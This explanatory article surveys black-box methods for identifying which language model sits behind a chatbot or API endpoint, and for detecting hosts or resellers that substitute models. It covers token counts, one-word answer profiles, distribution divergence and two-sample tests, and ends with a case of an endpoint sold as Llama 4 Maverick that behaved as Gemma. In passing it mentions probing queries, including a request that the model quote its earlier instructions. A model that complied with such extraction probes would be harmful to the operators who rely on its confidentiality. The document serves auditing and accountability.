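| An English sentence | 412 | 12 | 400 | 12 | 400 |
| A Chinese sentence | 418 | 18 | 400 | 23 | 395 |
| A line of computer code | 425 | 25 | 400 | 27 | 398 |
| A row of emoji | 416 | 16 | 400 | 19 | 397 |
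| A web address | 424 | 21 | 403 | 21 | 403 |

Against X, the difference is 400 for four of the five texts, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Against Y, each difference occurs only once, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Most likely, Wren and X share a tokenizer, and Larkfield's system prompt adds about 400 tokens to each request. The web address is the exception, perhaps because Larkfield's server altered it before sending it on. The tester has to start a new conversation for each text, or the earlier messages will inflate the count.

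X and Y have the same token counts for the English sentence and the web address, even though their tokenizers differ. Agreement on a few ordinary texts is therefore weak evidence that two models share a tokenizer. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, used 30 texts, including English, Chinese, source code, emoji, unusual spacing and web addresses. Chen chose this score over a correlation because it weights every text equally, while a few long texts can dominate a correlation.

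Chen tested whether the score could identify pairs of models from the same named family, such as two sizes of Qwen. Chen first compared 12 development pairs three times each, six from the same family and six from different ones. Related pairs had average scores from 0.79 to 1.00, while unrelated pairs averaged between 0.27 and 0.53. Chen then fixed the threshold at 0.725, which separated the two groups, before testing another 12 holdout pairs, which had played no part in choosing it.

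| | Development pairs | Holdout pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with usable results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Related pairs detected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Unrelated pairs correctly separated | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Half of the holdout pairs dropped out because the tester couldn't get enough counts. Some services limited how many requests the account could make, and one pair had no endpoint that matched the account's data-policy settings. Two Gemini models returned answers without token counts. Chen rightly treated these cases as missing, not as mismatches, because a blocked request provides no evidence about the tokenizer. But the method may be unavailable for the model an investigator wants to test.

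The two related pairs that the test missed were versions of Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4. The Qwen pair scored 0.54, just above the highest score for unrelated models in the development set, and the DeepSeek pair scored 0.43. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had also been paired in the development set, where versions without a date in their names scored 0.79. Chen could not tell why the dated versions differed. The tokenizer might have changed, or the services might have wrapped the requests differently or sent them to different hosts.

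The error rates are very uncertain because there were so few usable pairs. Chen's 95 per cent interval for the share of related pairs detected runs from 15 to 85 per cent. Both unrelated pairs were classified correctly, but that is compatible with a true rate as low as 34 per cent. Chen also decided which models were related from their public names, not their weights, so a missed pair might have had different origins.

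The result means that different token counts don't prove that the tokenizers are different. A high score is more useful because it supports the claim that two endpoints process text in the same way, provided that no intermediary has rewritten the counts.

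## Identifying the base model from its answers

Token counts can narrow the candidates to a group of models that share a tokenizer. A tester can then choose between them by comparing their answers with the chatbot's. Language models give the same answers to most everyday questions, but each answers some in its own way, and a few dozen one-word answers are usually enough to identify one model among nearly a hundred.

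### Why models make different small choices

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models mostly agreed. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of answers about trees, and "Sahara" 99 per cent of answers about deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

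Unusual answers that a model gives repeatedly help identify it, while popular answers are almost no help. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda for cheese and mango for fruit in all eight attempts, where most models said cheddar and apple. But different models often give the same unusual answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also said mango every time, and "mustard" made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers that weren't "ketchup". A tester therefore needs to ask many questions, because several models may share one unusual answer but seldom share a particular combination of them.

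These habits come from several stages of a model's construction. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) lists how the tokenizer splits the possible answers, how often words appear in the training text, the later stages of training and the software that draws each token. Parikh compared the training stages of three open models whose developers publish the weights after each stage. In all three, answers shifted most towards the common ones during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23 to 54 per cent at that stage. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer at all, since before that stage it only continues text.

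Later training can change a model's usual answers. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same original training run, yet their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Such changes help testers tell two versions apart, but they make Wren harder to trace, because the contractor's training may have removed some of the base model's usual answers.

The operator's temperature setting also affects the answers. Some models give unusual answers because they have a fixed preference, and others because they spread their choices widely. WizardLM-2 was among the most unconventional models at the normal temperature but gave the most conventional answers of all when Parikh set the temperature to zero. If Larkfield runs Wren at a low temperature, a fixed preference for gouda should still appear, but habits that depend on a wide spread will not.

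Factual mistakes can also distinguish models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions so obscure that a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer while other models give different ones.

### The procedure

Sending a chatbot questions chosen to expose its model goes back to Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*. They borrowed the idea from network security, where testers send unusual data to a remote computer to work out its operating system. They say a good question draws very different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model however an operator has configured it. From a pool of 50 questions they selected eight, which identified the model from among 40 with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Some of the eight look like attacks and others ask the model about itself, so an app's filters may block them. Later researchers have mostly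 used more ordinary questions.

The tester begins by listing the candidate models. For Wren, the list might include any model named in Larkfield's documents, any whose token counts match, and the models that companion apps commonly use. Different versions and sizes of a model count as separate candidates. An unnecessary candidate adds little work, so it is safer to include too many than to leave out the right one.

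The tester then builds a reference profile for each candidate by asking it every question several times, each time in a new conversation and with the exact wording that Wren will receive. The developer's own service is best for this, since a router may spread the requests over several hosts. A model that can either reason before answering or reply at once needs a profile for each setting, because its answers may differ.

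The tester then asks Wren the same questions. The app saves information about its users, so the tester should clear its memory or open a new account. Otherwise, an answer in one conversation could influence the next. The tester also needs to standardize the replies before counting them. Parikh's software reduces "A common color is blue." to "blue" and merges plurals and spelling variants, but it does not merge words that only look alike, such as "serenity" and "serendipity".

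A scoring rule ranks the candidate models. The tester should report the top two and the gap between their scores, since the winner alone doesn't show whether the result was close.

### Scoring one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, turned the census into an identification test for the 94 models that had given enough usable answers. A candidate model m receives the score

Σ log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V) ],

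added up over every answer from the unknown system. For each answer, n is the number of times that m gave it in its profile, N is the number of answers that m's profile holds for that question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. The fraction estimates how likely m is to give that answer. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the likelihoods, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

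The 0.1 is a pseudocount, a small amount added to every count so that one answer that a candidate had never given doesn't reduce its likelihood to zero. Such an answer still counts heavily against the candidate, but other answers can outweigh it.

Suppose that Wren, asked to name a smell, answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Model A said "petrichor" in 7 of its 8 samples and model B never did, and there are ten possible answers. The likelihoods are

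A: (7 + 0.1) / (8 + 0.1 × 10) = 7.1 / 9 = 0.789

B: (0 + 0.1) / (8 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.1 / 9 = 0.011

and the answer favours A by 71 to 1. The number of possible answers makes no difference to these odds, because both profiles contain eight samples and the 9 cancels out. Two more answers show how the evidence builds up.

| Request | Wren's answer | Model A | Model B | Odds for A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
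| Name a smell | petrichor | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 71 to 1 |
| Name a tree | oak | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Name a cheese | cheddar | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.18 to 1 |
| All three together | | | | about 15 to 1 |

"Oak" hardly changes the odds because both models produce it. "Cheddar" favours B by more than five to one, but "petrichor" favours A more strongly. The total compares only A and B, so a third model that also produces "petrichor" might fit the answers better than either.

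The odds also depend on the pseudocount. If it were 1 instead of 0.1, "petrichor" would favour A by only 8 to 1. Parikh tried several values and found that 0.01 worked as well as 0.1, while 1 lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

To measure accuracy, Parikh held back two of each model's eight answers to every question, built the profiles from the other six, and repeated this until every answer had been tested. Guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time.

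| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Right family, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

Ten answers identify the wrong model almost half the time, so they are only enough for a first look. Forty answers identify the right model more than 90% of the time. With all 96, the only mistakes were between models of the same family. New questions are slightly more useful than repeats, since asking forty questions once worked a little better than asking twenty twice.

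Some questions are much more informative than others. Parikh had a program choose the ten best using half of the samples, then tested them on the other half. With two answers per question, the chosen ten identified the model 81.1 per cent of the time, against 67.5 per cent for ten random questions. With the halves swapped, only four questions made the top ten both times: bird, dessert, landmark and reptile. "Name a reptile" separates the models well because its most common answer makes up only 27 per cent of the total. The questions were chosen using these 94 models, so their advantage would probably be smaller with others.

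The held-back answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could have made the task too easy. Parikh therefore queried ten of the models through another hosting company, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the guesses before looking at the key. Using all the questions, the method identified all ten, but with so few models, that result is consistent with a true rate as low as 69 per cent.

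With only the best twenty questions, asked twice, it identified eight of the ten. In one of the two failures, the true model came second by 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so the 40 answers favoured the wrong model by only about 1.3 to 1. Anyone who checked the runner-up's score would have reported a tie. In the other, the true model came third and was 5.9 behind, so the wrong model was favoured by about 365 to 1, which would look conclusive in a report. The formula treats eight samples as a good picture of a model's habits and every answer as independent evidence, so its odds are useful for ranking candidates but shouldn't be read as the chance that the winner is right.

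Parikh also used the method to audit 96 commercial endpoints, and found that a system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

### Comparing whole distributions

Bruckner asked fewer questions and repeated them many more times. The test has ten requests, including a random number, a favourite colour, a city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations. Bruckner collected 30 answers to each combination from most of the 165 models and 15 from the expensive ones, at a total cost of $34.44.

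Models are particularly bad at giving random answers. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53, and GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57.

To compare two such patterns, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P(a) and Q(a) be the shares of answers that two models give to a, and let M(a) be the average of the two. Then

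JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a) / M(a)].

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no answers. If one model always says 42, and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. Bruckner averages it over all the combinations that both models answered often enough. For a single combination, the typical divergence was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

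Bruckner found that 59.5 per cent of models had a nearest neighbour from the same family, against 18.4 per cent expected by chance. The rate varied a lot between families. Of the 21 GPT models, 90 per cent had another GPT model as their nearest neighbour, but only one of the 17 models in a mixed group labelled "other" had its nearest neighbour in that group. Those 17 came from unrelated companies, so there was little reason for them to resemble each other. Leaving them out would raise the overall figure to about 66 per cent.

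The same measurements can test a claim that a chatbot runs on a particular model. The tester sets a threshold and accepts the claim if the divergence is below it. Lowering the threshold means accepting fewer false claims but rejecting more true ones. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, was 7.3 per cent with all 40 combinations, 10.6 per cent with eight and 23.3 per cent with one.

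A 7.3 per cent error rate is fairly low for checking one claim, but it can produce several false matches in a search of a long list. If a tester compared Wren with 164 wrong models, about 12 would pass. Ranking the candidates would still show which was closest, although several might be nearly as close.

The main results of Parikh and Bruckner are not directly comparable, because one counts exact models and the other counts model families. But Parikh also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence on the one-word answers. With forty questions asked once each, choosing the model with the smallest divergence was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the likelihood score. One answer gives very little information about a whole distribution, so divergence works better with a few questions repeated many times, and likelihood with many questions asked once or twice each.

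Both methods work best through a programming interface. Bruckner fixes the temperature and the system prompt and turns off reasoning, which an ordinary app doesn't allow. Even a reduced test of 16 combinations, with 15 answers to each, needs 240 messages. Typing 40 one-word questions into an app is tedious but feasible.

### Questions that suit the app

A companion chatbot or an airline assistant may refuse an off-topic request, such as naming a reptile, or answer it in character. Li and colleagues avoid this by asking about the service's own subject. Their tool, AdaptPrint, has a language model write a question whose answer requires reasoning but takes a fairly predictable form. For example, it might ask a shopping assistant to compare two products for a customer with particular needs. Responses to an open request for a poem would vary too much between attempts, and every model would give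 the same answer to a simple factual question.

AdaptPrint then compares the app with the candidates in three ways. It asks each candidate the same question. It has each candidate continue the beginning of the app's reply and compares the result with what the app wrote. Finally, it asks the app and the candidates a follow-up question about the reply. Each similarity score is based half on closeness of meaning and half on shared runs of words. Working from the app's reply reduces the influence of the hidden system prompt, because the candidates start from text that the prompt has already shaped.

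Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 target models, each under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. Using six messages to the app, three opening questions and three follow-ups, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6 per cent of cases and among the top three in 90.3 per cent. With only one opening question, the rate was between 56 and 66 per cent. LLMmap identified the right model in 36.6 per cent of cases in the same test. A filter for off-topic messages would have blocked 133 of LLMmap's 144 messages, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 opening questions.

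AdaptPrint did badly on one model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, because that model's long replies share a smaller proportion of their phrases with any other text. The only public product tested was a Python helper on Poe, a chatbot site. The helper stated that it ran on GPT-4o mini, and AdaptPrint identified that model after two messages. This shows that the method can run in a chat window, but one success doesn't show how often it would be right there.

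A tester who wants to send even fewer messages could ask for numbers. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to write 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in one reply, choosing them by instinct. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, learned which numbers each model tends to pick and how each number depends on the ones before it. It identified the model 92.7 per cent of the time from one reply and 97.1 per cent of the time from four. The request fits in a chat window but looks nothing like normal use. Wren might well refuse, or stop after a dozen numbers, as a friend would.

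### Identification from ordinary conversation

Ordinary prose also contains traces of the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly!", while Claude tended to refer to "the text provided", and the models also used headings and lists differently. In a similar test of four open models, accuracy was 96.3 per cent for versions trained to follow instructions and 87.3 per cent for those without that training. This fits Parikh's finding that training after the first stage strongly affects a model's habits.

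White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, extended this to conversations with chatbots whose operators have given them a role. They wanted a test that a scammer watching the conversation wouldn't notice. A small Qwen model, the "detective", held normal conversations with each target on 70 subjects, such as complaining about slow internet or persuading a friend to go hiking. The targets were six base models under 40 system prompts, and the researchers collected 240,000 labelled conversations.

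The six models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. White and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the replies, along with stylistic features such as punctuation and sentence length. It identified the right base model 98 per cent of the time from a few turns of conversation. It also distinguished the two sizes of GPT-OSS with 95 per cent accuracy.

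The classifier only had to choose among six models, and it might have done worse with a dozen more. White and colleagues tested it by cross-validation across the whole collection and did not set aside any system prompts for this task, so it had already trained on conversations that used the same prompts. A tester of Wren would lack that advantage, and the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an operator's prompt that wasn't in its training data. Training it takes roughly 1,000 conversations for each combination of model and prompt. The tester can generate these with the candidate models, without sending anything to the app, but has to guess what sort of prompt the app uses.

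Recognising the system prompt was harder. Given two possible prompts, a classifier chose the right one 91 per cent of the time on average, but accuracy fell below 80 per cent when the two meant the same thing in different words. With a longer list of prompts, the best accuracy was about 63 per cent.

### Matching two conversations

Operators constantly write new prompts, and nobody can train a classifier on all of them. White and colleagues therefore built a second tool, which compares two conversations and estimates whether they came from the same base model with the same system prompt. It needs no earlier examples from either chatbot, but it does not identify the model. An investigator could use it to link two scam accounts or to check whether Larkfield also sells Wren under another name.

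The tool was trained on conversations from 15 system prompts and tested on five others. The test had 4,200 pairs from the same configuration and 4,200 from different ones. The chatbots in each "different" pair ran on the same base model and differed only in their prompts, which made them harder to tell apart.

White and colleagues report the results as an AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. The tool's AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations and rose to 0.94 when they combined 50 conversations from each chatbot.

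An AUC of 0.77 is too low to justify accusing anyone on the basis of one pair. At one threshold White and colleagues report, the tool found 37 per cent of the true matches and wrongly matched 9.5 per cent of the other pairs. Suppose an investigator compares one scam conversation with 1,000 others, of which ten come from the same source. The tool would flag about four of the ten, along with about 94 unrelated ones. With 50 conversations from each chatbot, the tool found 76 per cent of true matches, with a false-match rate of 7.3 per cent. An appendix lists another threshold for 50 conversations, at which the tool finds 96 per cent with a false-match rate under 5 per cent. The two sets of figures can't come from the same calculation, so it would be safer to plan on the worse one.

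Identification is harder from short conversations, but very long ones add little. In a test with GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC was 0.69 from the first turn alone and 0.87 from the first three. In conversations of 24 turns, later extracts were less informative than early ones. Starting many new conversations is therefore more useful than prolonging one. When White and colleagues had another model rephrase every reply, the AUC dropped by 0.10, but ten pairs of conversations were enough to bring it back to 0.94.

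The tool was also tested on 50 conversations with each of five publicly available airline assistants, collected in August 2026. Airline names were removed, and places and flight details were replaced, because an airline's name or destinations would have identified it. The strictest version of the test also left out the opening message. The AUC was 0.87 for one pair and 0.93 for 50. This test was easier than the laboratory one in one respect, because the airlines may have used different base models as well as different prompts. The figures are less certain than the number of test pairs suggests, because all 1,800 pairs reused the same 250 conversations from only five assistants.

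For the scam test, White and colleagues used conversations between suspected scammers and simulated victims on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. They compared 471 pairs of conversations involving the same account with 471 pairs involving different accounts. The AUC was initially 0.96, but much of that came from scripted messages that a scammer had sent to both victims. With the repeated messages removed, it fell to 0.81 according to the results section, though the introduction gives 0.87. The labels show only whether the same account was involved, and an account may change its model or have a person typing some of the messages.

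Nobody outside the airlines and the scam operations knew which base models their chatbots used, so White and colleagues could test only the matching on those chatbots. The 98 per cent figure for naming a base model comes entirely from chatbots the researchers had set up themselves.

### Choosing a method for an ordinary app

For an app with no programming access, the practical differences between the methods are the number of messages and the amount of preparation.

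| Method | Messages to the app | Main difficulty in a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| One-word answers (Parikh) | 40 or more | The persona may change the answers |
| Answer distributions (Bruckner) | 240 or more | Too many messages, and no control over the settings |
| List of numbers (Meng and colleagues) | 1 to 4 | The app may refuse or stop early |
| On-topic questions (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Each test needs new answers from every candidate |
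| Ordinary conversation (White and colleagues) | A few turns | About 1,000 training conversations per model and prompt |

For Wren, the on-topic questions are the best place to start. They take six messages, they look like normal use, and Li and colleagues tested them under long system prompts written in the style of real services. If they point to model X, the tester can check the result by asking Wren forty one-word questions. If both tests point to X, the case for X would be stronger, because the tests measure different habits. However, a fine-tune of X or a model trained on X's answers could also pass both tests.

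The one-word check should be more reliable if the tester gives the candidates a system prompt like Wren's, with a teasing friend persona and a few stored facts, before collecting their profiles. Li and colleagues found some support for this. LLMmap's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 57.4 per cent when its reference answers came from many system prompts instead of one general one. Most of that improvement probably came from the better references. The second test also had a shorter list of candidates, but the shorter list raised AdaptPrint's accuracy by only about six points.

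## Checking that a service runs the model it names

Unlike identification, verification starts from a claim, such as a hosting company's statement that its endpoint runs Llama 3.3 or a reseller's offer of access to GPT-5. The tester can check the claim without a list of candidate models, but a failed check usually doesn't reveal what is running instead. Zhang, Zhang and Qin note that most methods for testing endpoints report only whether someone has substituted the model.

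The tester needs a trusted source of the named model's answers, called the reference. If the developer has published the weights, the tester can run them. For a closed model such as GPT-5, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own service as the reference to check a reseller.

Wren is difficult to verify because Larkfield doesn't say which model it runs. A reporter who suspects model X could compare the two, but Wren's persona would make its answers differ from X's even if the suspicion were correct. Larkfield could much more easily check whether the hosting firm is running the model it was given, because Larkfield has a copy of the contractor's fine-tune, controls the system prompt, and can send test requests directly to the firm. Most published tests are designed for customers like Larkfield, who have programming access to an endpoint, not for users of an app.

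### The two-sample test

Many later papers build on the two-sample test introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). A two-sample test is a statistical method for judging whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The starting assumption here is that the endpoint and the reference are equally likely to produce any given text. The test rejects that assumption if their texts differ by more than chance can plausibly explain.

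The tester first chooses the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. The tester then collects about ten continuations of each fragment from the reference and ten from the endpoint, using the same temperature and length limit for both.

Next, the tester compares the continuations of each fragment in pairs and counts the positions at which both texts have the same character. Counting only identical texts would be simpler, but two long continuations are rarely identical, so the test would need many more samples. If R is the average similarity between two reference texts, E the average between two texts from the endpoint, and C the average between one of each, the distance between the two sources is

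D = R + E − 2C.

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose pairs of reference texts agree at 20 per cent of positions on average, pairs of endpoint texts at 22 per cent, and mixed pairs at 15 per cent. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same source, mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others, and the distance would be close to zero.

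The tester still has to find out whether 0.12 is larger than chance would produce. One way is to pool the texts, randomly relabel half as "reference" and the other half as "endpoint", and recalculate the distance, say, 1,000 times. If four of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.004. The tester reports a difference if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.01.

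In trials with known models, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting lower-precision weights or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. Even training on computer code noticeably changed the models' continuations of Wikipedia text. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

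In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from the model at both of two common levels of precision. Eleven failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the company did not see the results before publication. The results apply only to these services as they were in summer 2024. One of the nine companies, Anyscale, had withdrawn its endpoints by that August.

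### What "different" leaves open

A failed test doesn't show which model is running or why its answers differ. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Gao and colleagues noticed that its texts were also less varied than the genuine model's. Three continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews all gave the same publisher and year. Perplexity might have swapped the model, but a host running the right weights could produce the same pattern by ignoring the requested temperature.

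Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, say that such a test examines an endpoint's behaviour, not its weights. A hidden prompt, a search tool or a change of settings can also make an endpoint fail, and differences in serving software may too. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured large distances between copies of the same model, even when a reputable host was running one of them.

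Miao and colleagues therefore treat naming the substitute as a separate step. Their test prompts an endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, using five questions and 250 requests in total. It combines the p-values from the five questions into one. If the endpoint fails, a second calculation finds which of a set of known models best explains its choices, though the real substitute may not be in the set. They tested this second step only in simulations built from stored answers.

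Substitution is harder still to detect when an endpoint swaps the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts serve the same model with different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties. A test that allows for this variation has to tolerate fairly large differences, so it may miss a small share of substituted answers. When the researchers adjusted Model Equality Testing in this way, it never detected a substitute that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests.

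The paper's own method scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the named model had written it, then counts the extreme scores. Changing the temperature tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. In 13 of 16 settings, when a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time. The method needs the named model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it to check a claim about GPT-5.

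A dishonest host might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. For this reason, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognisable request patterns.

### What the unofficial resellers were selling

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, who had found that individuals ran most of the unofficial resellers, also tested three of the 17 services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Between September and December 2025, they compared eight models from each service, 24 endpoints in all, with the developers' official services.

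One study used LLMmap to find the closest matching model for each of 24 endpoints. Eleven matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but noticeably less closely than the official service did.

| Closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | 4 | GPT-4o mini matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash |
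| An older or non-reasoning version | 3 | DeepSeek Reasoner matched DeepSeek Chat |

The savings from supplying a cheaper model don't explain why four endpoints matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it might have made a profit even if it supplied the newer version. LLMmap may also have confused two models from the same family.

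LLMmap matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a much larger gap from such a small model, and suggest that a substitute can sometimes score close to the advertised model on standard tests. But LLMmap always returns the nearest of its reference models, and neither match was close, so the endpoints may have been running something else. Model Equality Testing also showed that both differed from the official GPT-5 in mathematics and science. The evidence that they didn't behave like GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B.

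LLMmap's identity check identified three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet these endpoints showed the largest fall in accuracy. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly, while the resellers' versions averaged about 37 per cent. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asked to move to another hospital. The official service chose the correct answer in all three attempts, while all three resellers chose the same wrong answer every time.

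Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the genuine model but reduced or disabled its reasoning to save money. But on the competition mathematics problems, where a lack of reasoning should matter most, Model Equality Testing found no difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and any of the three resellers' versions. That test missed nearly a fifth of the substitutions in their trials with known models, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. The three resellers' answers also agreed with the official ones almost equally often, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent of the time. The resellers might share a supplier or a setting, but the researchers say their evidence can't establish the cause.

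The researchers say a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. They call a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence a "deceptive model claim", but they don't say that the seller intended to deceive anyone. They don't extend the audit's results to the 14 resellers they didn't test or to later dates. They also don't treat a pass as proof that a model is genuine, because a good enough imitation could pass both tests.

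Chance errors are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. In trials with known models, LLMmap wrongly failed genuine endpoints 3 per cent of the time. That rate would produce, on average, fewer than one false failure among 24 endpoints. But the trials covered only three genuine endpoints, and a reseller's hidden prompt could cause more errors.

### An audit of 96 endpoints

On 2 October 2026, Parikh used the one-word questions to check hosts that sell open models through OpenRouter. Parikh sent each request to a specified host, with OpenRouter's automatic switching turned off, and asked each endpoint all 96 questions four times. Eight endpoints couldn't be scored, which left 96 that were each advertised as running one of 13 models. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

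Parikh analysed the answers with two tests. An endpoint passed the first if its advertised model had the highest likelihood score of the 94 known models. The second, a "peer test", compared each endpoint with the other hosts of the same model on the same day. The peer test doesn't need an official reference, but it could flag an honest host if most of the others were serving something else.

Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to run. The peer test flagged 22, including the four that didn't match. The other 18 were closest to the right model but answered differently from its other hosts, partly because hosts used different reasoning settings. Of the 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had it reason before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38 per cent of the time.

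Parikh's failure rate of 4 per cent is much lower than the 35 per cent that Gao and colleagues found, but the two tests have different standards. A host that stores a model at lower precision could fail Model Equality Testing and still pass Parikh's test, because its answers would still be closer to the right model's than to any other model's. Parikh's figure is also not comparable with the one for unofficial resellers, which sell closed models and hide where they get them.

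| Advertised model | Closest match | Rank of the advertised model | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st of 94 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Probably a reasoning setting |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Unresolved |

The reference profiles were slightly contaminated because Parikh had collected them through OpenRouter's normal routing, so some of the answers came from the suspect endpoints. Parikh rebuilt each profile using other hosts of the same model, and the same four endpoints still failed.

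### The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick

The suspect endpoint's one-word answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4 31B in the audit and in two later runs, one of which added a system prompt. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates in all three.

Parikh then asked the endpoint for its name and maker. In two of three attempts, it answered that it was Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. When Parikh asked about its instructions, it replied all three times that Google had trained it. Maverick endpoints at two other hosts named Llama and Meta every time. Earlier tests showed that a model's statement about its own identity is weak evidence, but here it agreed with the one-word answers and conflicted with the name the host advertised.

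The token counts were the third line of evidence. Parikh compared the number of input tokens billed for three messages.

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| A request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| A question about its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The endpoint's counts matched Gemma's exactly. A hidden prompt added to Maverick wouldn't easily explain them, because they differed from Maverick's counts by five, three and three rather than by a constant amount.

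The three kinds of evidence are convincing together because a single innocent error is unlikely to produce them all. For example, training a Llama model on Gemma's answers might make it output "Gemma" as its name, but wouldn't change its tokenizer. The conclusion that the model was the 31B version depends mostly on the one-word answers.

Parikh reported the finding to the host and OpenRouter on 14 October. The host replied that the endpoint was running Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick in a lower-precision format but did not address the token counts. The next day, OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts. By 20 October, the endpoint was no longer listed.

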